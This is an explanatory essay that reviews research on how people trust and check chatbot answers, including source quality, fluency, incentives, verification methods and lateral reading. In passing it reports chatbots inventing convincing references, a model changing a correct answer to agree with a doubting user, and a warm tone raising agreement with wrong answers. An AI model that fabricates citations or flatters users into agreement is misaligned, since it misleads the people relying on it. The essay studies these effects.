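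The two encyclopedias also cite different kinds of sources. Academic works make up about 27% of Wikipedia's references and about 10% of Grokipedia's. Material from private individuals, such as social media posts and personal blogs, makes up nearly five times as large a share of references on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Twenty-nine of the Grokipedia articles cited Grokipedia itself in September 2026, 269 times in all. These citations are a tiny fraction of the total, but they lead readers back to Grokipedia instead of to an outside source.

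Mehdizadeh and colleagues did not test whether the sources support the claims, or whether either encyclopedia is accurate. A source's type does not determine whether it is correct. The sample came from Wikipedia's most heavily revised articles, which may not be typical. A language model sorted the references into types, and human coders often disagreed with each other about the difficult cases.

*What did Elon change?* (2025) comes closer to measuring quality by using Wikipedia editors' ratings of sources. Sources rated "generally unreliable" made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's references and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. About one in eighteen Grokipedia articles cited at least one blacklisted source, nine times the proportion on Wikipedia. The comparison favours Wikipedia because it relies on its own editors' standards, but broader outside ratings of websites also placed some of Grokipedia's sources at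 the bottom of the scale.

A chatbot's references can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested four assistants that search the web, using questions phrased as if they came from a fact-checker or someone who already believed the claim. The phrasing had a small but significant effect on how credible the cited sources were, and the choice of assistant had a larger one. Believers and sceptics who read the same printed book see the same footnotes, so they can at least argue about the same evidence.

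### Fluency and conversation

Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information "fluency", and people tend to treat it as a sign of truth. Adults are more likely to believe that Osorno is in Chile if they read the sentence in a colour that stands out from the background. Bernard, Proust and Clément (2014), in *The medium helps the message*, found a similar tendency in young French children. In their first experiment, two recorded voices disagreed about which box held an object, and one recording had more background noise. Five-year-olds chose the clearer voice's box about 65% of the time and four-year-olds about 59%. Three-year-olds showed no preference. The children understood both recordings, and the noise had nothing to do with where the object was.

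Well-organised prose is also easy to take in, so a chatbot's answers probably benefit in the same way, although background noise is very different from bad writing. Fluency may once have been a slightly better guide to accuracy than it is now. A person who explains kidney dosing clearly has often had to learn something about kidneys, but a language model can write just as clearly about a made-up dose.

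Unlike a reader of print, a chatbot user can ask the source of a claim how it knows, and the reply may expose a contradiction or provide a source to open. If the chatbot just repeats the claim confidently, the user has no more reason to believe it but may still feel reassured. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* reports experiments in which people found information more credible when it came in a conversation than when it appeared as static text. The researchers attribute this partly to social presence, the feeling of dealing with somebody. Participants only watched or listened to other people's supposed exchanges, and the researchers expect the effect to be stronger when people have the conversation themselves.

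Conversation can also make people more critical. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, participants judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant. Leaving out the restaurant's grade reduced that likelihood much more in a conversation than in a Yelp listing. After a conversation, people were also more likely to remember that the grade was missing. In ordinary talk, people are suspicious when someone leaves out an obvious point. But this suspicion depends on noticing that something is missing, so it doesn't protect people from a chatbot that invents a grade.

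### How people rate chatbots against other sources

In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) found that people judged texts from ChatGPT and Wikipedia to be about equally credible. They showed 606 people short texts on subjects such as the US Senate, half from Wikipedia and half from the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023. Some participants saw the texts in a ChatGPT window, some on a Wikipedia page and some with no design. The design didn't make much difference to credibility either, though people found ChatGPT's writing clearer and more engaging. These results suggest that people don't judge texts only by features that give grounds for belief. If they did, a chatbot's answer without references should usually seem less credible than an encyclopedia article.

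Participants were not wrong to rate ChatGPT's texts as highly as Wikipedia's, since the researchers had checked ChatGPT's texts and found no major mistakes. The researchers had also removed the links and references from the Wikipedia texts, which took away one of the best reasons for preferring them. The experiment mainly shows that, without references, readers did not give Wikipedia extra credit for how its articles are produced.

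*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* reports an experiment in which people read the same health information, some of it true and some false, as a chatbot conversation, an online article or a forum discussion. Overall, they rated the chatbot and the article about equally, and they rated true information above false information in every format. But they found false information more credible in the chatbot conversation than in the article. The forum had the highest ratings of all, which suggests that the conversational format was persuasive whether or not a machine took part.

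An experiment in Germany in February 2024 seems to point the other way. In it, 1,059 adults were asked to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. They all read equivalent, accurate information, but some believed it came from a chatbot called ChatAI and others believed it came from a human scientist. On a scale from one to seven, the scientist averaged 5.64 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11. The information averaged 5.38 for credibility when readers believed it came from the scientist and 4.96 when they believed it came from the chatbot.

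The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to think of a machine as free of personal bias. Instead, participants considered the scientist more objective, which accounted for much of the difference in trust. For both the scientist and the chatbot, people rated text as more credible when it unfolded gradually, like a live chat, than when it appeared all at once. In an earlier experiment with 508 people, the same team found that adding a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown had almost no effect.

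These results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments compared different things. Each participant in the German experiment rated either a machine or a professor, and the professor has most of the advantages of a named author. Huschens and colleagues offered no human expert, and in the health experiment the alternatives were an article and a forum. People can therefore rate a chatbot below a professor and still rate it as highly as a webpage, or higher. In the German experiment, both the scientist's name and the chat format raised trust.

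In the German experiments, people who already liked chatbots also gave them much higher ratings, and most participants at the time were undecided or negative. Chatbots have since become more familiar and more capable, so the scientist's lead of half a point may have shrunk. Most participants read or watched something that a researcher had prepared and then filled in a questionnaire about it, so the ratings measure trust rather than how much people rely on a source in practice.

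The health experiment should worry people most, because a format that mainly increases belief in false texts makes them harder to tell from true ones. A format that made every text slightly more believable would do limited harm if most of the texts were true.

### Teachers, search engines and talking machines

Children now meet talking machines before they can read. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, tested 180 Chinese preschoolers, most of them three or four years old, with a voice assistant, a robot or a person that had been either accurate or inaccurate. The children believed accurate devices and doubted inaccurate ones, but they generally trusted people even after mistakes. Children this young do not seem to regard machines as infallible.

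Older children do not always keep track so carefully. In *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* (2020), Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues gave 114 Spanish schoolchildren and 57 undergraduates a booklet of science questions. Each question had two answers, one shown with a photograph of their own teacher and the other with a picture of a computer showing Google. On questions they could not answer, the ten-year-olds and the undergraduates at first chose the teacher nearly two-thirds of the time, while the seven-year-olds had no clear preference. Then one of the sources gave an absurd answer, such as that the sound a dog makes is called "cratting". Almost everyone got that question right, but most did not lose trust in the mistaken source, and the ten-year-olds became more likely to choose its answers.

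The researchers suggest that participants may have excused the mistake or taken it as a joke. It was also only one mistake, from a source they already knew. Preschoolers in experiments like the Chinese one usually hear an unfamiliar speaker name several ordinary objects before it teaches them a new word, so they have more evidence of whether it is reliable. Outside the laboratory, children usually ask a voice assistant about things they don't already know, so they cannot tell from its answers whether it is right.

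## How users decide whether to check an answer

Suppose a woman is repairing her washing machine and asks a chatbot which pump fits it. The pump costs £100 and the shop does not accept returns. Before buying it, she could look up her machine in the manufacturer's parts list, which would take a few minutes. A check like this pays when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance, as she sees it, that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds and fixes an error if there is one, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking.

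Say she puts p at 0.10 and values the time the check takes at £2. The parts list is confusing, so she puts d at only 0.6. The check is worth 0.10 × 0.6 × £100 = £6 on average and costs £2, so she should check. With the other figures unchanged, the check would not be worthwhile if p were below about 0.033, or if the pump cost less than about £33.

She can also use the rule to choose between checks. Phoning the manufacturer might catch 90% of errors, which would be worth £9, but she would spend time on hold that she values at £6. That leaves a gain of £3, compared with £4 from using the parts list, so the less thorough check is better here. For a £1,000 part, she should phone.

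Few people do this calculation, but it predicts that people who weighed the pros and cons even roughly would check more when a mistake would be serious, when they doubted the machine and when checking was easy.

### What the rule leaves out

A check can also do harm, because the woman might misread the parts list and swap the right pump for a wrong one. If this happens 5% of the time when the chatbot is right, checking costs her another 0.90 × 0.05 × £100 = £4.50 on average. That reduces the £6 benefit to £1.50, less than the £2 of time the check takes, so she should not check.

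A check that tends to confirm errors is worse than no check, even if it takes no effort. Online searches can have this effect. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news in which searching made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

The woman also doesn't know p or d. If she thinks the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time when the true figure is 10%, she will value the check at £1.20 and skip it. That will be a bad decision even though she followed the rule correctly. Her estimate of p comes largely from her earlier experience with chatbots, and she may never have discovered some of their mistakes.

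The rule also depends on the same person doing the check and suffering the loss. An office worker who checks a letter uses her own time, while a mistake may mainly hurt a customer. The rule also covers only checking and accepting, although people can often decline to act or admit that they don't know.

### Whether costs and rewards change behaviour

Researchers had found that showing people an AI system's explanation along with its answer did not reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) drew on behavioural economics to propose that whether explanations reduce overreliance depends on how people weigh effort against benefits. They then varied how hard the task was, how easy the explanation was to understand and how much money people earned for doing well.

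Explanations reduced overreliance on harder tasks, compared with showing the AI's answer alone. Reading an explanation can take much less effort than solving a hard problem oneself, but it saves little effort on an easy one. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. A larger bonus also reduced overreliance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much pay people would give up for an AI's help. Participants accepted lower pay to get help on a harder task, or to get an AI whose explanations were easier to understand. They conclude that overreliance is "at least, in part, a strategic choice".

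These results support the part of the rule about effort fairly well. They don't show that people choose wisely, because someone can respond sensibly to a bonus while badly misjudging how often the machine is wrong. Later experiments have tested how money affects checking when people use chatbots, and others have recorded what people do when checking is easy and optional.

### What people did when researchers logged their browsing

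In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the 199 participants could check each of the chatbot's six answers by pressing a "Web Search" button on the same page. The team chose questions on which websites disagree. One asked which animals, other than primates, first showed they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot's wrong answer, Asian elephants, also appears on many websites.

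Under the rule, participants had little reason to check answers. The study offered £12.50 an hour plus a 10p accuracy reward per question. If the chatbot was wrong half the time, even a perfect check would be worth only 5p on average, or about 14 seconds at that hourly rate. Yet on each question, more than 60% of participants opened at least one other page. They may have wanted to be right, or to do what the researchers seemed to expect.

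Participants were about equally likely to open pages from outside AI whichever question they were answering, although the rule also predicts that people will check some answers and not others. They were no more likely to open one when the chatbot was wrong. They were somewhat more likely to do so when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, with odds about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation of perceived difficulty.

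Trust in chatbots was a much stronger predictor. Participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about one-fifteenth the odds of opening a page from outside AI. The figure is so extreme partly because so many people checked either always or never. People with more trust were also more likely to send the chatbot further messages, and some of them were in effect asking it to confirm its own answer.

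The experiment shows that checking is largely a personal habit, but it is weaker evidence that low trust causes the habit. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude people brought to the experiment. However, participants answered the trust questionnaire last, so some may have reported low trust because they had checked answers and caught mistakes.

The participants probably also checked more than people do in everyday life. Most people who started the survey left after learning they had to install a browser extension that recorded the pages they visited. The researchers also removed anyone who chose the chatbot's answer every time and finished in under five minutes. They wanted to exclude people who weren't trying, but someone who trusted the chatbot completely would have behaved the same way.

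Hardly any participants used the chatbot's references. The researchers had instructed it to provide links and kept only answers whose links worked, but those links accounted for only about 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened. Clicking a link takes too little effort to have put people off. They may have expected that any page the chatbot picked would support its answer, which would make the check nearly useless, or they may just have found the search button more convenient.

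Participants who opened more pages outside the AI were no more accurate, which suggests that the checks people did make were not very effective on these questions.

### How a friendly tone affected agreement

Half of the experiment concerned tone. Some participants used a neutral chatbot, and others used a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to discuss the topic further. When the answer was wrong, participants' odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot.

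Warmth may make people agree more with answers, whether the answers are right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that its effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance. The experiment did not detect a difference in accuracy between the two groups.

The chatbot's warmth did not change how often people checked. The researchers suggest that it influenced participants afterwards, when they had found sources that disagreed and had to choose between them. The rule covers only the decision to check, so it doesn't account for this influence. Participants may not have noticed it, since only seven mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided what to believe, and four of those saw it as a bad sign.

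### What people say makes them check

In surveys, people often mention how much a mistake would matter. In the winter of 2024–25, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, mostly open-ended questions for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025). About 11% of those who used language models volunteered that they adjusted their trust to the situation. One respondent said they would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions outside their own knowledge, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and shopping.

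Another respondent trusted the information completely when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. Taken literally, this mixes up p and L, because a chatbot doesn't become less accurate when the answer matters more. But it still leads this person to check more when a mistake would be serious, which is the right behaviour.

People also check when an answer conflicts with what they expect. Among respondents who said they had encountered hallucinations, 58% recognised them by the poor quality of the content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Many participants in the browsing experiment said they checked when an answer sounded wrong.

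This works only when the user's expectations are right. In one of six questions, Yazan and colleagues asked participants which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress that lived in Nepal and northern India, but the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito. Many people have heard that mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal, so the mistake would have sounded right to them. Across the six questions, participants who felt more familiar with a topic were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

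Surveys may also miss errors that sound right. About 14% of Ryser and colleagues' respondents weren't sure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. One had not noticed any but could not rule it out, which is probably the most accurate answer many users could give.

Surveys also suggest that people check AI output fairly little. Ryser and colleagues cite two, both involving accounting firms. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. In a survey by EY, fewer than a third of users regularly checked what AI produced. The two figures seem to agree but may measure different things, because someone who skipped one check last month and someone who never checks could both say they rely on unchecked output.

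Logged behaviour can differ from people's descriptions of it. After the browsing experiment, participants explained in their own words how they had decided whether to believe the chatbot:

| | Own description | Logged use of pages from outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Always checked | 33 | 82 |
| Checked sometimes | 115 | 54 |
| Never checked, or did not mention checking | 51 | 63 |

More than half of the participants said they checked when something prompted them to, but only about a quarter varied their behaviour from question to question. The comparison is rough, because some people checked with other chatbots instead, and all six questions were hard enough that a selective person might have checked every one. Still, people who say they decide answer by answer often seem to be following a habit.

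In the experiment, more people checked every time than said they did, although people might be expected to exaggerate how carefully they check. The experiment can't show whether employees in the business surveys also understated their checking, because nobody logged what they did.

### When an answer removes the doubt

All of this assumes that the user has some doubt. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether having an answer available removes that doubt. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the football team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. Some participants had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got almost every answer wrong.

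In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The AI tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it. A hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer, so some participants who answered may have been unsure.

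The other three experiments added payments for half of the participants, who earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining. In the fourth experiment the researchers reminded these participants of the payments at every question, and in the fifth they also displayed the AI's answer automatically, without waiting for a request.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
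|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With rewards and penalties, people who had the AI got more questions right, and in the third and fourth experiments they asked for advice less often. In the fourth, the average fell from 5.27 requests to 4.53 over the six questions. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without the AI. By subtraction, 76% of their answers in the paid half of the fourth experiment were wrong, which would cost them an average of about 6 cents a question, compared with about half a cent for people without the AI.

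Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that having the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but none of the three experiments supported this. Money had a small effect and the AI had a large one, whether or not the other was present.

The confidence ratings from the third experiment help explain why. When money was at stake, people without the AI rated their confidence at about 38 out of 100 on average, and people with it at about 74. Under these payments, answering makes sense when the chance of being right is above 50%. If the ratings roughly reflect how likely people thought they were to be right, those with the AI had good reason to answer, given what they believed. Their mistake was in their estimate of p, the chance of an error. Because the rule multiplies p by L, raising the stakes has little effect on someone who hardly suspects an error.

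### The objection that the questions were rigged

The researchers deliberately chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so the low accuracy is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use. Newer models that the team tried, including GPT-5.5, often answered even these questions correctly, although all of them failed on the hardest one.

Participants in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues didn't know the AI's advice was bad, and anyone whose usual chatbot is good at film trivia had some reason to expect a right answer. Their willingness to follow the advice could therefore have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the bad advice rules this out. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

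The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so access to the AI caused the fall in declined answers. Some people must also have given up a right answer, or one they could have reached, for the AI's wrong one. In the unpaid groups, the share of right answers was 27.5% without access to the AI and 9.2% with it. If participants had used the AI only where they would otherwise have declined to answer, that share would not have fallen.

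Paying people for accuracy also helped some of them resist the advice, though its quality was the same whether or not they were paid. The researchers did not record whether those people looked the answer up, remembered the film or guessed, so the experiments show that people relied less on the advice when paid, but not necessarily that they checked it more.

### Puzzles that people could check for themselves

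A film detail is hard to check without finding the film, but people could check the puzzles in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) with a little arithmetic. The puzzles were adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents instead of 5, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

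In the first of three experiments, 359 people attempted seven such puzzles in a laboratory. Two-thirds of them could consult ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time.

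People without ChatGPT solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access to it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those with access were also more confident overall (77% compared with 65%), although about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after each puzzle, people were about as confident when ChatGPT had misled them as when it had helped.

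Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and let it replace their own reasoning. They distinguish it from deliberately handing a task to a tool, as people do with a calculator. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time. They rejected its answer and found the right one 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time.

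"Surrender" is a stronger term than the experiments justify. Shaw and Nave applied it to every case of following a wrong answer, but they did not observe how people reached their decisions. Somebody could work through a puzzle, make the usual mistake and then see that ChatGPT agreed. This must have happened fairly often, because ChatGPT's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. It is substantial, but much less dramatic than the 80% figure.

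The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds for each puzzle. This should have made checking harder, and if people check less when it is harder, those with the time limit should have followed more wrong answers. But people followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). The limit mainly made people worse at the puzzles, with or without ChatGPT, so those who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one.

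As in the browsing experiment, people's habits differed. In the second experiment, 170 participants used ChatGPT once or not at all, and their accuracy barely depended on whether it was right. The other 315 did much better when it was right and much worse when it was wrong. People who said they trusted AI more also followed more wrong answers, although here too the researchers asked about trust after the puzzles.

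In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

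Some of the improvement probably came from people working harder. With pay and feedback, accuracy rose by 15 percentage points when ChatGPT was wrong, but it rose by 22 points on a puzzle that people had to solve without ChatGPT. It is also unclear how much each incentive contributed, because everyone who got the money also got the feedback. Money gives people more reason to avoid mistakes, while feedback can show them that the chatbot makes mistakes. In the film experiments, money alone raised accuracy with the AI by only 5 to 7 points. Feedback may therefore have accounted for much of the improvement here, though the tasks and payments were too different for a firm comparison.

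## How people check, and which methods find errors

In the washing machine example, d was the chance that a check would find an error. That chance depends on the kind of error as well as the method. Looking up an article's title nearly always exposes an invented reference, but it doesn't show that a chatbot has misread a real one.

Suppose a journalist asks a chatbot whether people who get news from chatbots go on to read the original reporting. It replies that only 4% of them regularly do, and cites the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of an annual survey of news audiences. The chapter exists and contains the figure, but the claim is wrong because the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, most of whom don't use chatbots for news. Among those who do, 42% say they always or often click through, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key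 findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026).

The journalist is invented, but the mistake is easy to find in print. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news but "only 4 percent regularly click through to original sources". Most people would take the second figure to mean 4% of users.

### Judging by plausibility

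People's quickest check is to compare the answer with what they already know. It takes seconds and catches absurdities and mistakes on familiar subjects.

For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for half an hour each. The participants thought aloud while doing tasks of their own that they had already planned, and did not know that the study was about checking. All of them used what they already knew to judge whether answers were accurate. One had already looked at a paper, so she noticed that the summary named the wrong version of a model. She didn't correct it because the difference didn't affect her work.

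Checking whether output seems plausible is least useful to people who know little about the subject. The researchers checked selected details in summaries of papers they knew, but often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. One read about a method she had never heard of and called it "I guess, useful". The journalist's 4% figure would probably seem plausible too, since it fits the common belief that people don't bother to click.

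The study can't show how many errors got past the participants, because Visani Scozzi and colleagues did not mark the answers. People thinking aloud also tend not to mention quick decisions to accept something. Many participants used GPT-4o, now an old model, so they may have seen more invented references than people would today.

### Opening the cited source

To check a reference properly, a reader has to find the source, confirm it is the one the chatbot described, find the claim, and read enough of the surrounding text to understand it in context. This usually takes a few minutes, or much longer for a difficult paper. People often stop after one or two of these steps.

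Trying to look up a cited source is enough to expose an invented one. One participant in the City study asked a chatbot for sources three times. The chatbot gave made-up references in a convincing academic format and kept repeating the same two links, which were only partly relevant. The participant looked for one of the references on the page it linked to and in the academic search engine Google Scholar, but couldn't find it in either place.

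Real sources that don't support the claim are harder to catch. Several participants received papers whose titles matched their question but whose contents did not. One said she could not have known this without checking the paper itself. Another used Consensus, a search tool for research papers, which wrongly labelled a paper a systematic review (a structured survey of earlier studies). He opened the link, believed the label and discarded the paper because he didn't want reviews.

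Searching within a document saves time but depends on matching its wording. One researcher pasted "mind perception theory" into the search box of a paper and found nothing. She removed "theory" and found the passage. Others failed because the chatbot had rephrased the source or because they couldn't remember its exact words.

If the journalist searched for "4%", she would find a sentence saying that 4% of "respondents overall" click through from AI. If she checked only the number, she would think she had confirmed the claim. To catch the mistake, she would have to notice the words "respondents overall" or read the explanation just before them that the sample includes non-users.

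A successful check can also make people less careful. The researcher who searched for "mind perception theory" also checked a quotation, found its two halves in separate sentences of the paper, and decided it was correct. She didn't check the next two quotations.

Even a careful reader can miss errors in the source itself, or evidence that the chatbot never found. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that answers questions from a database of food research. When someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the system looked up gout but did not recognise spinach as a food to look up. The only sign of this was a missing row in a table. Lee and colleagues conclude that users cannot verify information that is missing both from what the system retrieved and from their own knowledge. This is true within the system, but users could still find the information elsewhere.

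It is unclear how often people open sources. On average, 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often do, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds better. The browsing experiment by Yazan and colleagues logged what people did, and hardly anyone used the chatbot's links. People who use chatbots for news are also unusually interested in news, so other chatbot users may click less.

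People don't always open a source to check it. Among people who get news from chatbots and click through to the source, 51% say they want more detail. But chatbot users who click through are more likely than people arriving from search engines or social media to say they want to verify the story or learn about its source.

### Lateral reading

Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it and its author. The term comes from *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017). Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students evaluate live websites. Participants could go anywhere online and talked through their decisions.

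In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a group of perhaps 200 to 500 that split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. In another task, participants had to find out who was behind minimumwage.com, which argued against raising wages. The site named a nonprofit research institute as its parent, but Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, had created both.

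| | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page, among those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Traced minimumwage.com to Berman | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to trace it, among those who succeeded | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

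One fact checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name. He read its Wikipedia entry, which linked to newspaper and campaign group reports, and returned to the article after another minute or so. He then recognised its advice that "no group should be singled out" as an argument against programmes to protect gay pupils.

Most historians stayed on the site and read it closely, as they would a document in an archive. Seven of the ten mentioned the article's list of references, and several said it made them trust the article more. The journals listed were real, but the historians hadn't checked whether the references supported the article. Students were often impressed by the layout, the logo or the web address, and 60% judged the College the more reliable source.

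People who left the page to check it also needed some skill at searching. One historian typed the minimum wage site's name as separate words and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. A fact checker looking into the parent institute skipped the first four results, chose an entry that described the institute as a front group, and followed a quotation in that entry to a radio report.

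The tasks suited lateral reading because they depended mostly on finding out who ran each site. Minimumwage.com concealed who was behind it. The College stated its social positions openly, but at a glance it looked like a neutral medical body. The groups were also small. The study shows that professionals can read laterally quickly and well, but it doesn't show that other people will do so if told to. Teachers have since built lessons around the method.

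A chatbot's answer has no page or author to investigate, and the company's reputation is weak evidence about any one answer. If the answer has references, a reader can check those instead, as one City participant did by looking up an author's publications and affiliations in a directory. But an answer may combine material from many places, so one reputable source doesn't show that the rest is reliable. One chatbot listed 33 sources, but no more than five appeared in the text of its answer.

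If a chatbot gives no references, the reader can ask for some. The chatbot may then find pages that fit what it has already written, which may not be where the claim came from. Lateral reading can still show whether those pages are trustworthy. It would not help the journalist, though, because she would learn that the Reuters Institute is a respected research centre at the University of Oxford, and the mistake is in how the chatbot used the institute's figure.

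### Searching afresh

A reader can search for the claim online, instead of starting from the chatbot's references, and compare what several sites say. This takes a few minutes and can catch mistakes that reliable pages contradict, even when the chatbot gives no sources. It works badly when the pages that come up repeat the mistake.

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports the five experiments on false news mentioned earlier. In the first, 3,006 Americans saw news articles within two days of publication, and some of them, chosen at random, were encouraged to search online before judging whether the articles were true. Six professional fact checkers rated the same articles. Encouragement to search raised the share of ratings that called a false or misleading article true by 5.7 percentage points, from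 roughly 30% to 36%. The effect on a seven-point scale of how true the article seemed was too small to distinguish from chance.

In the second experiment, people rated an article, searched and rated it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed to false. The experiment had no comparison group that rated the article twice without being told to search, so some people might have changed their minds anyway, but the first experiment did have a proper comparison group and found an effect in the same direction. The effect was similar three to six months later, when fact-checking organisations had had time to respond.

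Aslett and colleagues think part of the explanation is "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable information. Low-quality sites copy stories from one another, including distinctive phrases, so someone who searches for one of those phrases may find several pages that agree only because they have the same origin. In the fifth experiment, which recorded people's Google results, those who saw lower-quality results were more likely to believe false articles.

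A chatbot's mistake may be easier to catch with a web search than a popular false story, because often nobody else has published the mistake. There is little direct evidence for this. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong gave 15 people ChatGPT's true-or-false verdicts on 30 statements about Alzheimer's disease. Two of the verdicts were wrong. Participants judged the verdicts first without Google results and then with them.

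When participants saw the search results, they failed to recognise an average of 6.3 of the 28 right answers, down from 8.4 when they saw the answers alone. They also accepted an average of 1.47 of the two wrong answers, up from 1.00, but this increase narrowly missed statistical significance. They took 82 seconds per statement instead of 39. Two wrong answers are too few to conclude much about overreliance, and everyone saw the answers alone first, so practice may have affected the results. Participants who explored the links more deeply were better at spotting wrong answers.

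If the journalist searches for "only 4% click through", she may find The Decoder's summary and mistake it for a second source, when it reports the same survey. A more neutral search for how often chatbot users open news sources is more likely to lead her to the 42% figure.

### Asking the same model again

A user can repeat the question in a new conversation or ask the chatbot to check its answer, which takes seconds. This can reveal that the answer varies, as it did with the antibiotic doses, but it is unlikely to catch a mistake that the model makes every time. If the user expresses doubt, the model may also change a correct answer to agree with the user.

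A narrower request can be more useful. One City participant asked whether a paper mentioned a particular impairment and got the information she needed. Another asked why the chatbot had called their example a "deductive inference", but got no clear explanation and turned to a paper they already knew. The journalist could ask "4% of whom, and on which page?" This would give her a passage to look up, which is better evidence than another assurance.

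About a third of people who use chatbots for news say they ask the chatbot how reliable a source is. The chatbot may describe an outlet's reputation correctly, but the user then has to check that answer too.

### Asking a different model

A second model may have different weaknesses from the first. In the browsing experiment, people who consulted other AI sources tended to be more accurate. One City participant put his question to both ChatGPT and Gemini and was pleased to find "some common answer". Such agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

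Suppose one checker catches a share a of the errors, and another catches a share r of those the first one missed. Together they catch

a + (1 − a) × r.

If one checker catches 71% of errors and a second catches 66%, together they could catch about 90%, provided the second does as well on the errors the first missed as on the rest. If the second catches only errors that the first also catches, the pair still catches 71%. The second checker's overall catch rate isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

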